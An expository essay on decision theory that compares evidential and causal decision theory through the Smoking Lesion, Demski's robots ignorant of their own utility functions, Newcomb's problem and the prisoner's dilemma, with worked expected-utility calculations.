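1. The lesion influences Susan's choice only by influencing her beliefs and desires.
2. Susan knows what her relevant beliefs and desires are.
3. Given that knowledge, her choice is no further evidence about the lesion, so the lesion is equally probable whether she smokes or abstains.
4. When the probabilities are the same for both options, EDT never prefers a dominated option.

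Arif Ahmed defends the first two steps at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), as assumptions about mental causation and about how well agents know their own minds. The third step follows from them, and the fourth is the general result about EDT and dominance.

Susan should still be upset to notice a craving, since it raises the probability that she has the lesion from 0.5 to 0.9. But she already knows about the craving by the time she chooses, and abstaining won't lower that probability.

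### Conditioning on the decision

Richard Jeffrey, whose theory of utility underlies most versions of EDT, had a related proposal in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He distinguished between deciding on an act and performing it, since something might always intervene between the two. An option is *ratifiable* if it has at least as high an expected utility as every alternative, on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. In symbols, a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

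V(a | decide on a) ≥ V(b | decide on a).

Jeffrey suggested choosing ratifiable options. Suppose the lesion influences what Susan decides, but not whether she carries out her decision. She gives the lesion a probability of 0.8 if she decides to smoke and 0.2 if she decides to abstain, whatever she then does.

| | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding to smoke | −70 | −80 |
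| After deciding to abstain | −10 | −20 |

Smoking is better in both rows, so only smoking is ratifiable. This is still true when the lesion spoils the pleasure of smoking. Smoking then has a value of −78 and not smoking −80 in the first row, and the values are −12 and −20 in the second.

Unlike the tickle defence, this argument doesn't require Susan to feel anything in particular, but it does need a further justification. A final decision to abstain, if carried out, would still be much better news than a final decision to smoke (−20 compared with −70). If agents should choose whatever would be the best news, it is not obvious why Susan should compare values only within each row. In the tickle defence, Susan's craving gives her the bad news before she decides, so no decision is better news about the lesion than any other.

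The result also depends on the assumption about how decisions fail. Suppose that people with the lesion often decide to abstain and then smoke anyway. Smoking after a decision to abstain would then be evidence of the lesion. If it raised the probability of the lesion above 0.3, smoking would be worth less than −20 in the second row, and abstaining would be ratifiable after all.

### Agents with poor self-knowledge

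EDT can favour abstaining even when Susan's impression of her own desires is fairly reliable. Suppose she belongs to the population of 800, and her impression of whether she has the craving is right 90% of the time, with errors that are independent of everything else. If she seems to notice a craving, her choice is still some evidence about whether she has one, because people with the craving usually smoke. The lesion has a probability of about 0.89 if she smokes and 0.55 if she abstains, so smoking is worth about −79 and abstaining about −55.

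With these numbers, EDT would recommend smoking only if she were right at least about 98% of the time. If the lesion spoils the pleasure, the required accuracy rises above 99.8%, because someone who probably has the lesion can expect little pleasure from smoking. The tickle defence is therefore much more fragile when abstaining is only weakly dominated, since a small leftover correlation can outweigh a dominance gain close to zero.

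One response is that decision theory concerns ideally rational agents, who know their own minds. In his 1981 paper, Lewis granted that this defence might work for fully rational agents, but he denied that it was enough, because we can also ask what it would be rational for a partly rational agent to do. It would be strange if Susan had a reason to avoid cigarettes only because she was bad at introspection.

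Other lesions might leave no felt sign. If a lesion simply made Susan's hand reach for the packet, smoking would not be a choice, and decision theory would not apply. A harder case is a lesion that changes how people reason, perhaps by making dominance arguments more convincing to them. Susan could then know all her desires and still learn something about whether she has the lesion from being persuaded by an argument for smoking. The first step of the tickle defence then fails, and EDT may recommend abstaining. Abram Demski has constructed a case with a similar gap in self-knowledge, in which robots cannot observe their own preferences.

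Such a lesion is very different from the one in the original story. It affects the reasoning that leads to the choice, much as Newcomb's predictor responds to that reasoning, so people who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem might not object to abstaining from smoking here. The intuition that Susan should obviously smoke probably comes largely from imagining an ordinary craving, and in that case EDT can also recommend smoking.

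### Whether the case is well-posed

Another defence of EDT concerns where Susan's probabilities could have come from. Suppose that everyone in the population has Susan's utilities, follows EDT and believes the figures of 0.8 and 0.2. They all abstain. If half of them have the lesion, half of all abstainers have it, and there are no smokers to compare them with. If they notice this and stop treating smoking as evidence of the lesion, they all smoke, and half of all smokers have it. Whatever they believe, their choices are never correlated with the lesion, so the figures could not have come from studying them. On this view, the case is ill-posed because it gives an EDT agent a belief that the behaviour of EDT agents could never support.

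The simplest reply is that the statistics describe other people. Most smokers follow no decision theory, and a survey of them could easily find 80% and 20%. This explains how the figures might arise, but not why Susan should apply them to herself. If one person in a hundred followed EDT, the survey results would be almost the same, even though those people's choices would still be uncorrelated with the lesion. If Susan knows she is one of them, their figures are more relevant to her than the survey's.

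One could instead stipulate that the correlation holds among people like Susan. In an online discussion called *The Smoking Lesion*, one contributor who thinks Susan should abstain imagines that, even among people who knew about the lesion, everyone who ever smoked had it and developed cancer, while nobody who abstained had it. With Susan's utilities, smoking would then be worth −90 and abstaining 0. A commenter there accepts that people in this situation could tell from their decision whether they had the lesion, but denies that they could choose whether to have it.

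The stipulation makes it easier to believe that the correlation applies to Susan, but it also changes what the lesion must be like. If even well-informed people who think carefully about the problem smoke if and only if they have the lesion, the lesion must influence either their reasoning or their ability to act on it.

Mistakes could also sustain the correlation. Suppose that half of the population has the lesion and everyone tries to abstain, but 4% of people with the lesion smoke by accident, compared with 1% of the rest. Then 80% of smokers have the lesion, as do about 49% of abstainers. Smoking is worth −70 and abstaining about −49, so EDT still favours abstaining, and the population's behaviour fits its beliefs. But this correlation comes from accidents, and someone who knows they are deliberately choosing to smoke is not smoking by accident, so the tickle defence may apply again.

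Defenders of the case can also point out that decision theory evaluates choices by the agent's beliefs, including false ones. Susan might believe the figures because she misread a newspaper. If she also believes that they apply to someone in her exact position, EDT recommends abstaining, however poor her evidence was. The charge of ill-posedness therefore does not show that EDT always respects dominance, only that population statistics alone are not enough for EDT to recommend abstaining. One must also assume that Susan's own choice, made for her own reasons, is evidence in the way that other people's choices are.

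### Holding the common cause fixed

A more direct way to bring EDT into line with CDT is to hold the lesion itself fixed. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls a version of EDT "naive" if it uses correlations uncritically, and "sophisticated" if it in effect conditions on confounders, the factors that produce a misleading correlation between acts and states. If we hold fixed that Susan has the lesion, smoking gives her −90 and abstaining −100; if we hold fixed that she lacks it, the values are 10 and 0. Smoking is better in both cases, so the argument doesn't require her to know whether she has the lesion or to feel any craving. Vassend thinks that Eells and Jeffrey were both doing this less explicitly, using the tickle and the decision, respectively, in place of the lesion.

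Sophisticated EDT still needs a way to determine what an agent should hold fixed. Susan should hold the lesion fixed because smoking doesn't influence it, but the student who wondered whether to study was wrong to hold fixed whether she would pass, because studying influences the result. It is hard to see how EDT could make this distinction without using causal knowledge, which many of its defenders wanted to keep out of decision theory.

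Vassend argues that even with this knowledge, conditioning on confounders cannot do everything that CDT does. His examples are about leaving things alone. Suppose you own a machine with a hidden dial, which is equally likely to be up or down, and a switch that normally matches the dial 90% of the time. The machine works only when they match. You can force the switch up, force it down, or go to the cinema. (The numbers here are added to Vassend's example.) Forcing the switch breaks its connection with the dial, so the machine then works only 50% of the time. Two claims seem true:

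- Going to the cinema does not change the probability that the machine will work.
- Forcing the switch, in either direction, lowers that probability.

Together, the two claims imply that you should leave the machine alone. But if every probability comes from a single distribution, as in EDT, they can't both be true. The overall probability that the machine works is a weighted average of its probabilities given each of your options. If you expect to interfere with probability 0.2, the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, so learning that you will go to the cinema raises it to 0.9. An average can equal its largest component only if the smaller ones have no weight. Conditioning on a confounder wouldn't help, because nothing here is producing a misleading correlation.

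In the version of CDT that Vassend favours, an act is an intervention in a causal system. One probability distribution describes the system when no one intervenes, and an intervention such as forcing the switch changes that distribution. Going to the cinema does not, so the machine still has a 90% chance of working, and both claims are true.

EDT nevertheless recommends the right option in this example, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend accepts that EDT can do so if its defenders give up the first claim, but he thinks this has a drawback. If your computer freezes about once every three weeks, you would naturally give it a two-thirds chance of getting through the coming week without freezing. A follower of EDT can't adopt this as an overall probability while also believing that trying to repair the computer would make things worse.

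A defender of EDT could reply that the two-thirds figure comes from weeks in which nobody tampered with the computer, so it estimates how the computer will behave given that you leave it alone, which is the probability EDT needs. This reply seems reasonable, although Vassend would say that it relies on causal reasoning to choose the right conditional probability. He points out that if EDT may use any causal reasoning, Susan can set her probability of cancer given smoking equal to the one that CDT uses. EDT and CDT would then never disagree about her. This point seems stronger to me than the one about the computer, because defenders of EDT must then explain which reasoning about conditional probabilities they allow.

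### How much the verdict should count

Egan asks readers to set aside their theories, imagine themselves in Susan's position and consider whether they would smoke. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, thinks this gives intuitions about cases the wrong role. DiGiovanni shares the intuition that one should smoke. But to judge that one should smoke is just to judge that there are good reasons to smoke, so those reasons must justify the judgment. An intuition about the case can help us find them, but it does not make them stronger.

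DiGiovanni bases the intuition about the Smoking Lesion on the idea that we should not make decisions in order to "manage the news". That idea has to be convincing in other cases too. DiGiovanni also has a strong intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, because the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same, but this also looks like managing the news. DiGiovanni thinks someone with both intuitions should ask whether each reason is convincing in its own right and, if the two conflict, which one to give up, rather than look for a theory that fits both intuitions.

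*How to not do decision theory backwards* accepts that a strong intuition can be a sign of good reasons that nobody has yet put into words, but considers it weak evidence where people rarely find out whether their intuitions are right. The Smoking Lesion is an extreme example, since nobody has learned from experience how to handle it. Many readers' intuitions about the case are also influenced by what they know about real cigarettes.

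Egan's appeal to intuition also counts against CDT. In Egan's Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot, but she knows that most people who shoot have a lesion that ruins their aim at the critical moment. Suppose her probability that she would hit if she shot is 0.6 overall, but 0.3 conditional on her shooting. CDT uses the first figure and values shooting at 2, so it recommends shooting. EDT uses the second and values it at −4. Egan thinks that shooting would be irrational, and that CDT gets this case wrong for the same reason it gets Susan's right, namely that it ignores what the choice is evidence for.

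Unlike Susan, Mary has no dominant option. Shooting is better than not shooting if she would hit and worse if she would miss. One could therefore agree with Egan about Mary and still conclude from dominance that Susan should smoke.

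## Robots that cannot see their own preferences

The tickle defence works for Susan if she can notice her craving before she decides. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski designed a case in which the agent has no such feeling to notice. He also thinks the original case is ill-posed, so the new one needed a correlation that holds even when every agent follows EDT.

### The hunter's list

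Suppose there are equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers get 10 units of utility from smoking. The others don't care for it and lose 1 because they have to find something to smoke. All robots assign −100 to their own destruction. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list.

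Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that makes its decisions. The decision module combines the beliefs with the robot's utility function to calculate each option's value. The belief module has no information about the utility function and can't observe the calculation. A smoke-lover therefore values smoking at 10 without believing that it is a smoke-lover, and its actions are its only evidence about its type.

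| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Half of these outcomes never happen, since all the smoke-lovers and none of the other robots are on the list. They still matter to the calculation because a robot that doesn't know its type has to consider both columns. Smoking strictly dominates abstaining by 10 for a smoke-lover, while abstaining strictly dominates smoking by 1 for the other robots.

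### Why no simple pattern lasts

Under EDT, a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 100 × P(list | smoke) and abstaining at −100 × P(list | abstain). It prefers to smoke if smoking raises the probability of being on the list by less than 0.1, and to abstain if smoking raises it by more. The strength of the evidence depends on how often each type of robot smokes.

Demski assumes that every robot smokes at least occasionally, at some small rate e, as an experiment or by mistake. Otherwise, there might be no smokers from whom to estimate the first probability.

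Suppose first that both types smoke only at rate e. Smoking is then no evidence of a robot's type, and the probability of being on the list is 0.5 whether or not it smokes. A smoke-lover values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes.

But if smoke-lovers regularly smoke and the other robots don't, almost every smoker is on the list and almost every abstainer is safe. A smoke-lover then values smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so it abstains. Smoke-lovers therefore have a reason to deviate from each pattern.

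### The equilibrium

The stable pattern lies in between, with smoke-lovers smoking slightly more often than the others. Let them smoke at rate ke, while the other robots smoke at rate e. Since the two types are equally common, the probability that a smoker is on the list is k/(k + 1). Almost all robots of both types abstain, so abstaining is hardly any evidence, and an abstainer's probability stays close to 0.5. A smoke-lover finds the two options equally good when

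10 − 100 × k/(k + 1) = −50.

This gives k/(k + 1) = 0.6, so k = 1.5. With 10,000 robots of each type and an e of 1%, the numbers are as follows:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lovers | 150 | 9,850 |
| Other robots | 100 | 9,900 |

Of the 250 smokers, 60% are on the list, compared with 49.9% of the abstainers. A smoke-lover values smoking and abstaining at about −50 each. The other robots value smoking at −61 and abstaining at −50, so they smoke only at rate e.

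The pattern corrects itself. If smoke-lovers smoked less often, smoking would become weaker evidence and they would prefer to smoke, while if they smoked more often, they would prefer to abstain. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations could explain why some smoke-lovers smoke and others with the same values don't.

In the terms used for Susan, the dominance gain from smoking is 10, and the news term for abstaining is also 10 (0.1 × 100). EDT therefore permits a smoke-lover to abstain but doesn't require it. Even so, 98.5% of smoke-lovers take the strictly dominated option, and each of them gets −100 when it could have had −90. A robot following EDT would strictly prefer to abstain only if it believed that smoke-lovers smoke more often than they do in equilibrium. It might believe this if most other robots followed CDT, but then it would be applying other agents' statistics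 to itself, which was the problem with Susan's survey.

A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* worked out the equilibrium for other mixtures of robots and checked it with a simulation. If a share n of the robots are smoke-lovers, and n is below 0.9, they smoke at k times the error rate, where

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²).

For n = 0.5, the bracket is 2 and k is 1.5, as above. For n = 0.8, k is 2.25. As n approaches 0.9, k grows without limit, because a robot that already puts its chance of being on the list at nearly 0.9 can't get much more bad news.

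Above 0.9, even certainty of being on the list would raise the probability by less than 0.1. Smoking openly becomes possible, and smoke-lovers smoke with probability

p = 10 − 9/n.

If 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, for example, about 53% of the smoke-lovers smoke. Only 90% of abstainers are then on the list, so abstaining is modestly good news, which exactly offsets the lost pleasure of smoking.

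CDT smoke-lovers don't need these equations, because they use the same probability of being on the list for both options, which makes smoking always better by 10. They all smoke and get −90, while the other robots abstain and survive. Smoking less doesn't protect the EDT smoke-lovers either, because the hunter uses the list to choose its targets.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Some decision theorists think an agent should choose a policy before it receives any evidence, and then follow it. Demski calls such an agent "updateless", and was partly looking for a case that updateless EDT would get wrong. Choosing early doesn't help the smoke-lovers because they have the same preferences at the start and are just as ignorant of them.

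A commenter suggested a different set of policies, under which each robot could turn itself into a CDT agent that consults the hidden utility function. Smoke-lovers would then smoke and the others would not. Demski replied that non-smoke-lovers would resist this because they don't know which utility function their successor would find. They would expect it to smoke in some cases, which they would consider a waste. They would rather write their preferences into the successor, but that would reveal their type, and the original problem would return. The commenter accepted the reply.

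### A table that CDT gets wrong

Johannes Treutlein objected that ignorance of one's own utility function can be used against CDT just as easily. Treutlein's version keeps the hunter and the robots' ignorance, but the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy, but later makes it terribly sick if it is still alive.

| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
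| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Other robot abstains | 0 | 0 |

If half the robots are smoke-lovers, a CDT smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40. Abstaining is worth 0, so it abstains. But every smoke-lover is on the list, and smoking would have given it 10.

An EDT smoke-lover can do better. The other robots have no reason to smoke, whatever they believe about the list, so a robot that smokes is almost certainly a smoke-lover. Given that it smokes, the smoke-lover expects to be on the list and values smoking at about 10.

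The EDT robots don't always reach this result. Smoking is worth more than 0 only if at least nine-tenths of smokers are on the list, so smoke-lovers must smoke more than nine times as often as the others. If all robots smoke only at the error rate, smoking is worth −40 to an EDT smoke-lover too, and everyone keeps abstaining. So there are two stable patterns, and Treutlein assumes the better one.

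This example makes it harder to blame EDT alone for what happened in Demski's case, because the robots' ignorance can also make CDT choose badly. It doesn't show CDT choosing a dominated option, since neither option dominates the other for a smoke-lover here.

### Two uses of one utility function

Treutlein traced both mistakes to an inconsistency in how the robots calculate. In Demski's case, a smoke-lover works out

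V(a) = P(list | a) × u(a, list) + P(no list | a) × u(a, no list),

where u is its own utility function. The second probability is the probability that it is *not* a smoke-lover, but the utility next to it is a smoke-lover's. The robot is ignorant of its type in one factor of the product and uses its type in the other.

A consistently ignorant robot would weight each type's utility function by the probability that it is that type. For smoking, it would combine the smoke-lover's −90 with the other robot's −1, and for abstaining, −100 with 0. Both types would then do the same calculation and make the same choice, so their actions would give no evidence about their type. If the two types are equally common in Demski's case, smoking comes to −45.5 and abstaining to −50, so all the robots would smoke.

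This removes the correlation, but the non-smoke-lovers now lose 1 on something they don't want. A robot that averages over both utility functions can't act on its own preferences, and the average assumes that the two types' utilities have a common scale. Treutlein's diagnosis explains where the puzzle comes from, but it isn't obvious that one would want a robot to decide by the consistent calculation.

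### The magic sword

Another commenter defended CDT by retelling Treutlein's example as a story about a sword. People in a kingdom are either good or evil, and may not know which. The sword guides a good person to heroic deeds but afflicts an evil one with lifelong itching. A good person assigns taking the sword a value of 10 if they are good and −90 if they are evil, and assigns leaving it a value of 0. An evil person assigns taking it a value of 0 if they are good and −100 if they are evil. The resulting table matches Treutlein's except for one entry, which the commenter thought should have been 0 in Treutlein's table too.

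Suppose that most people in the kingdom are evil. Someone who is good but doesn't know it would seem foolish to pick up the sword. CDT recommends leaving it, and the commenter thinks this is clearly the right advice. The problem rules out extra information from introspection, such as a warm feeling at the thought of using the sword for good, which might lead someone to conclude that they are good.

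The story makes CDT's caution look sensible, although it doesn't fully answer Treutlein. The warm feeling is extra information, but the claim that only good people would choose the sword follows from the payoffs, which everyone in the kingdom knows, so an agent can use that claim without introspecting. The agent has no evidence *before* choosing, and the disagreement is about whether evidence that comes with the choice may count in favour of making it.

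### Attempts to combine the two theories

Demski took Treutlein's example seriously and looked for a rule that would handle both tables. The first attempt, for choices between two options, compared each option with the alternative while keeping the evidence from that option fixed:

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(b)).

The second term is the expected utility of switching to b after learning that one would choose a. In Demski's own case, the gain is 10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so smoke-lovers smoke.

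In Treutlein's case, smoking also has a gain of 10, assuming only smoke-lovers smoke. But Treutlein pointed out that abstaining has a gain of 90 − 100 × P(list | abstain), which is more than 10 whenever the probability is below 0.8. With equal numbers of robots, the probability is at most about 0.5, so abstaining has a gain of at least about 40. The rule therefore tells smoke-lovers to abstain, just as CDT does. Demski agreed that the rule had failed.

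Demski then described a less artificial example, about a football fan who can never remember which team they support. When they buy merchandise on impulse, they nearly always pick the right team's, and they hate owning anything else. Suppose there are four teams, the right mug is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10, and the fan's impulse purchases are right 95% of the time. EDT values buying a mug at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. CDT gives each mug a one-in-four chance of being right and values it at −5, so a fan who follows CDT doesn't buy one. CDT seems to ignore useful information because it comes from the choice itself.

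Demski next proposed a rule that turned out to be Jeffrey's ratifiability, applied to an option's expected effects. In the original robot case, it recommends smoking to smoke-lovers, because smoking is worth 10 more to them than abstaining, whatever they learn about themselves. In Treutlein's version, both smoking and abstaining pass. A smoke-lover that learns it will smoke knows it is on the list and prefers to smoke, but one that learns it will abstain remains unsure and finds smoking too risky.

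The rule therefore needs a way to choose between the two options. Picking the one that gives better news would repeat the earlier mistake. If smoke-lovers assigned a utility of −1,000 to being smoke-lovers, they would abstain to stay uncertain about their type, even though abstaining wouldn't change it.

### When self-knowledge returns

The robots' problem depends on their being unable to learn how they themselves behave. *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, a follow-up that Demski wrote later in 2017, gives conditions under which the two theories agree. The agent chooses a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for its options, and gives each option at least a small probability. Only options with the highest expected utility may get more than that. There are two further conditions:

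- The agent knows which mixed strategy it will choose.
- Nothing except the mixed strategy directly influences which option the agent then takes.

Under these conditions, the strategy screens off the action from any hidden causes, so CDT and EDT assign the same values and allow the same strategies. This argument is a more precise form of the tickle defence, and it doesn't require the agent to know anything else about its motives.

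The robots violate the first condition. In equilibrium, a smoke-lover smokes at rate 1.5e and the other robots at rate e, so a smoke-lover that knew its own rate could infer its type. It would then expect destruction either way and prefer smoking (−90) to abstaining (−100), so the equilibrium would disappear.

The second condition is that the agent's randomisation is free of outside influences, so that nothing correlated with the hidden facts can interfere between the strategy and the action. Demski calls this the hardest assumption of the argument to accept in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018). Demski also added a note to *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* expressing less confidence in its general conclusion, because the framework cannot represent XOR blackmail. In that case, EDT pays for good news even though the agent may know its own mind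 perfectly.

### How odd the robots have to be

Demski admits that the robots are "simply a bad agent design", but thinks they are a fair model of one aspect of people's ignorance about their own values. Demski also does not find the design unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017, although the case is only a toy example. Demski leaves open whether EDT goes wrong in the same way under more ordinary failures of self-knowledge.

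One commenter described a more normal agent. It can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with even odds, or first do a calculation that lowers its payoff by 10 and moves the probability of success to 99% or 1%. Under CDT, calculating first is worth 34.5 and trying immediately is worth −450. The commenter argued that an EDT agent couldn't always calculate first. If it did, it would see trying as evidence that the calculation had gone well, and would value trying immediately at 89. The commenter therefore expected it to calculate usually but sometimes to try without calculating. Demski replied that the agent knows it hasn't done the calculation yet, so trying can't be evidence of its result. The commenter withdrew the example, except as an indication of how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT differ.

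In *Can you control the past?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith accepts that EDT gives the intuitively wrong answer in the robot case. He reports Paul Christiano's reply that any decision procedure can make choices that look bad if the agent lacks a critical fact. Carlsmith doubts that this excuses EDT, since an agent should be able to avoid such a mistake even if it is unsure about parts of its own psychology. The CDT robots support his doubt, because they lack the same fact and smoke anyway, but Treutlein's table supports Christiano's reply, because in it the CDT robots get 10 less than they would if they knew the fact.

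Carlsmith also sees a difficulty with repairing EDT by giving the agent complete self-knowledge. The more the agent knows about what influences its decision, the closer EDT comes to CDT, and Carlsmith is interested in EDT largely because, unlike CDT, it recommends cooperating with a copy. The robots need much less self-knowledge than that. If a smoke-lover's belief module had access to the utility function that its decision module already uses, the robot would know it was on the list, and EDT would recommend smoking.

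## Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Susan's choice was evidence about her health, and a robot's about its type. In Newcomb's problem, a choice is evidence about a forecast of that choice.

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this.

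| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes ("two-boxing") strictly dominates taking only the opaque one ("one-boxing"), because it pays $1,000 more in each column. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing, whatever the probability that the opaque box contains the million.

For EDT, let a be the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose that it is the same given either choice and that utility is proportional to money. Then

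V(one box) = 1,000,000a,

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a).

One-boxing has the higher value when the predictor's accuracy, a, is above 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The theories conflict even when the predictor is poor, since at 51% accuracy one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. The dominance gain from two-boxing is always $1,000, while the news term for one-boxing is $1,000,000 × (2a − 1), which is $20,000 at 51%.

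### Two principles in conflict

Nozick saw the problem as a clash between two principles that both seem right, maximising expected utility and not choosing a dominated option. He returned to it in Gardner's magazine column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), after reading the letters readers had sent in. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. The other 22 suggested ways to cheat or thought the situation was impossible. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, by contrast, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

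Many of the one-boxers argued that the dominance principle doesn't apply. It requires states that are probabilistically independent of the options, they said, and the contents of the box are not. The accuracy of the forecast is independent of the choice, but if we use that to define the states, the dominance disappears:

| | Forecast correct | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
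| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Nozick had considered this solution in his original essay and rejected it because of another example. A man knows that his father was either S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who did not have it. The gene for the disease also tends to make people scholarly. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he reasons that becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. He concluded that dominance reasoning fails only when the options *influence* the states.

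The example has the same weakness as the Smoking Lesion, because the man's preference for academic life already gives him evidence about the gene. Nozick also warned against relying too heavily on such parallels. He argued that whatever makes one case clear and another difficult may be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers a parallel must also explain why the difficult case is less clear. He applied the same standard to one-boxers who had compared Newcomb's problem to one in which the agent moves first and in full view.

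### The other prisoner as a predictor

Newcomb's predictor is hypothetical, but people often face prisoner's dilemmas. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, two separated prisoners can each take $1,000 (defect) or leave it (cooperate). If one prisoner leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the forecast.

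The only apparent difference is in what the million depends on. In Newcomb's problem, I get it if and only if the predictor expects me to leave my thousand. Lewis changes this condition step by step, and claims that no step affects what it is rational to do:

1. The predictor need not make the forecast in advance. It matters only that my choice has no influence on it.
2. Nobody has to make a forecast at all. The million could depend on any process whose outcome would have justified one.
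3. Simulation is such a process. Someone could put a replica of me in the same situation and see whether it takes its thousand.
4. The replica may be imperfect, and the most readily available one is another person in my situation, such as the other prisoner.

I get my million if and only if the other prisoner leaves their thousand, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Since the other prisoner is in the same position, the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

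The fourth step relies on the required accuracy being low. Lewis averages the probability that the replica and the agent choose alike given that the agent takes the thousand and the probability that they do so given that the agent leaves it. EDT recommends leaving the thousand if this average exceeds (1 + k)/2, where k is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With k = 0.001, the threshold is again 50.05%.

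Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems side by side. If EDT and CDT must disagree in a Newcomb problem, then the dilemma with a stranger from the earlier section is clearly not one. Lewis accepts that the theories agree when the partner resembles the agent too little or the payoffs make k too high, but he would still call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem.

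Lewis thinks people should answer both puzzles the same way. He would take both boxes, and he would defect no matter how certain he was that the other prisoner would choose as he did.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers usually leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) presents Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's version of the argument against CDT based on this difference. They argue that one-boxing has higher average returns than two-boxing, and that everyone can see this. CDT therefore commits people to the option that foreseeably does worse, which a theory of rational choice shouldn't do.

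In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. When they chose, their opaque boxes were already empty, and leaving the thousand behind would only have made them poorer. They failed to get rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". A good predictor of behaviour can reward any kind of irrationality.

Lewis nevertheless admits that a one-boxer can consistently reject this reply. He imagines a predictor that instead leaves a million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If the subject knows about this policy and trusts the predictor's accuracy, the case is contradictory, because expecting a million to come with a choice gives that choice the higher evidential value and so makes it rational by EDT's standard. A follower of EDT can therefore miss out on such a reward only by surprise, whereas two-boxers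 know in advance that they will probably miss it. Lewis calls the result a standoff. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), agrees that the argument from riches doesn't settle the dispute.

In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer suggests that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create rather than the wealth they end up with. A two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever was already there, and a one-boxer adds nothing. This measure fits CDT well, but it assumes that people create only what they cause, and one-boxers may not accept it as the right measure.

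Weatherson gives a more damaging reply, a game in which followers of EDT are the ones who foreseeably end up poorer. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. The chooser then announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon that has predicted the chooser's whole strategy tries to guess how the coin landed. If the announcement tells the demon nothing, it guesses at random. The chooser's payoffs are as follows:

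| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Up is better whatever the demon guesses. After tails, a follower of EDT expects a correct prediction and a payoff of 44 if they choose Down, but a random guess and an average payoff of 34 if they choose Up. They choose Down, so their announcements reveal how the coin landed, and they average 42 over the game. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up after tails too, so the demon has to guess and the chooser averages 127.

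The 400 that makes the difference is available only after heads, so it's irrelevant to a decision made after tails. If that amount were anything between 0 and 60, both theories would give the same advice as before, but EDT would earn more. Weatherson concludes only that EDT's defenders can't use long-run riches as the test, not that EDT is wrong. He leaves open whether the argument works for theories that choose a whole policy in advance.

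### How similar the other player must be

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. As in Lewis's version, each player chooses between taking a small sum and giving the other player a larger one. Defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and cooperating adds 2 to the other player's.

Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates given that I cooperate, and r the probability that they cooperate given that I defect. Then

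V(C) = 2p,

V(D) = 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r.

EDT recommends cooperating when p − r exceeds 1/2. With an exact copy, p is 1 and r is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. With someone who cooperates 70% of the time if I do and 30% if I don't, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6, so EDT recommends defecting despite a strong correlation. This condition agrees with Lewis's formula, which for k = 1/2 requires the two players to choose alike with an average probability above 75%.

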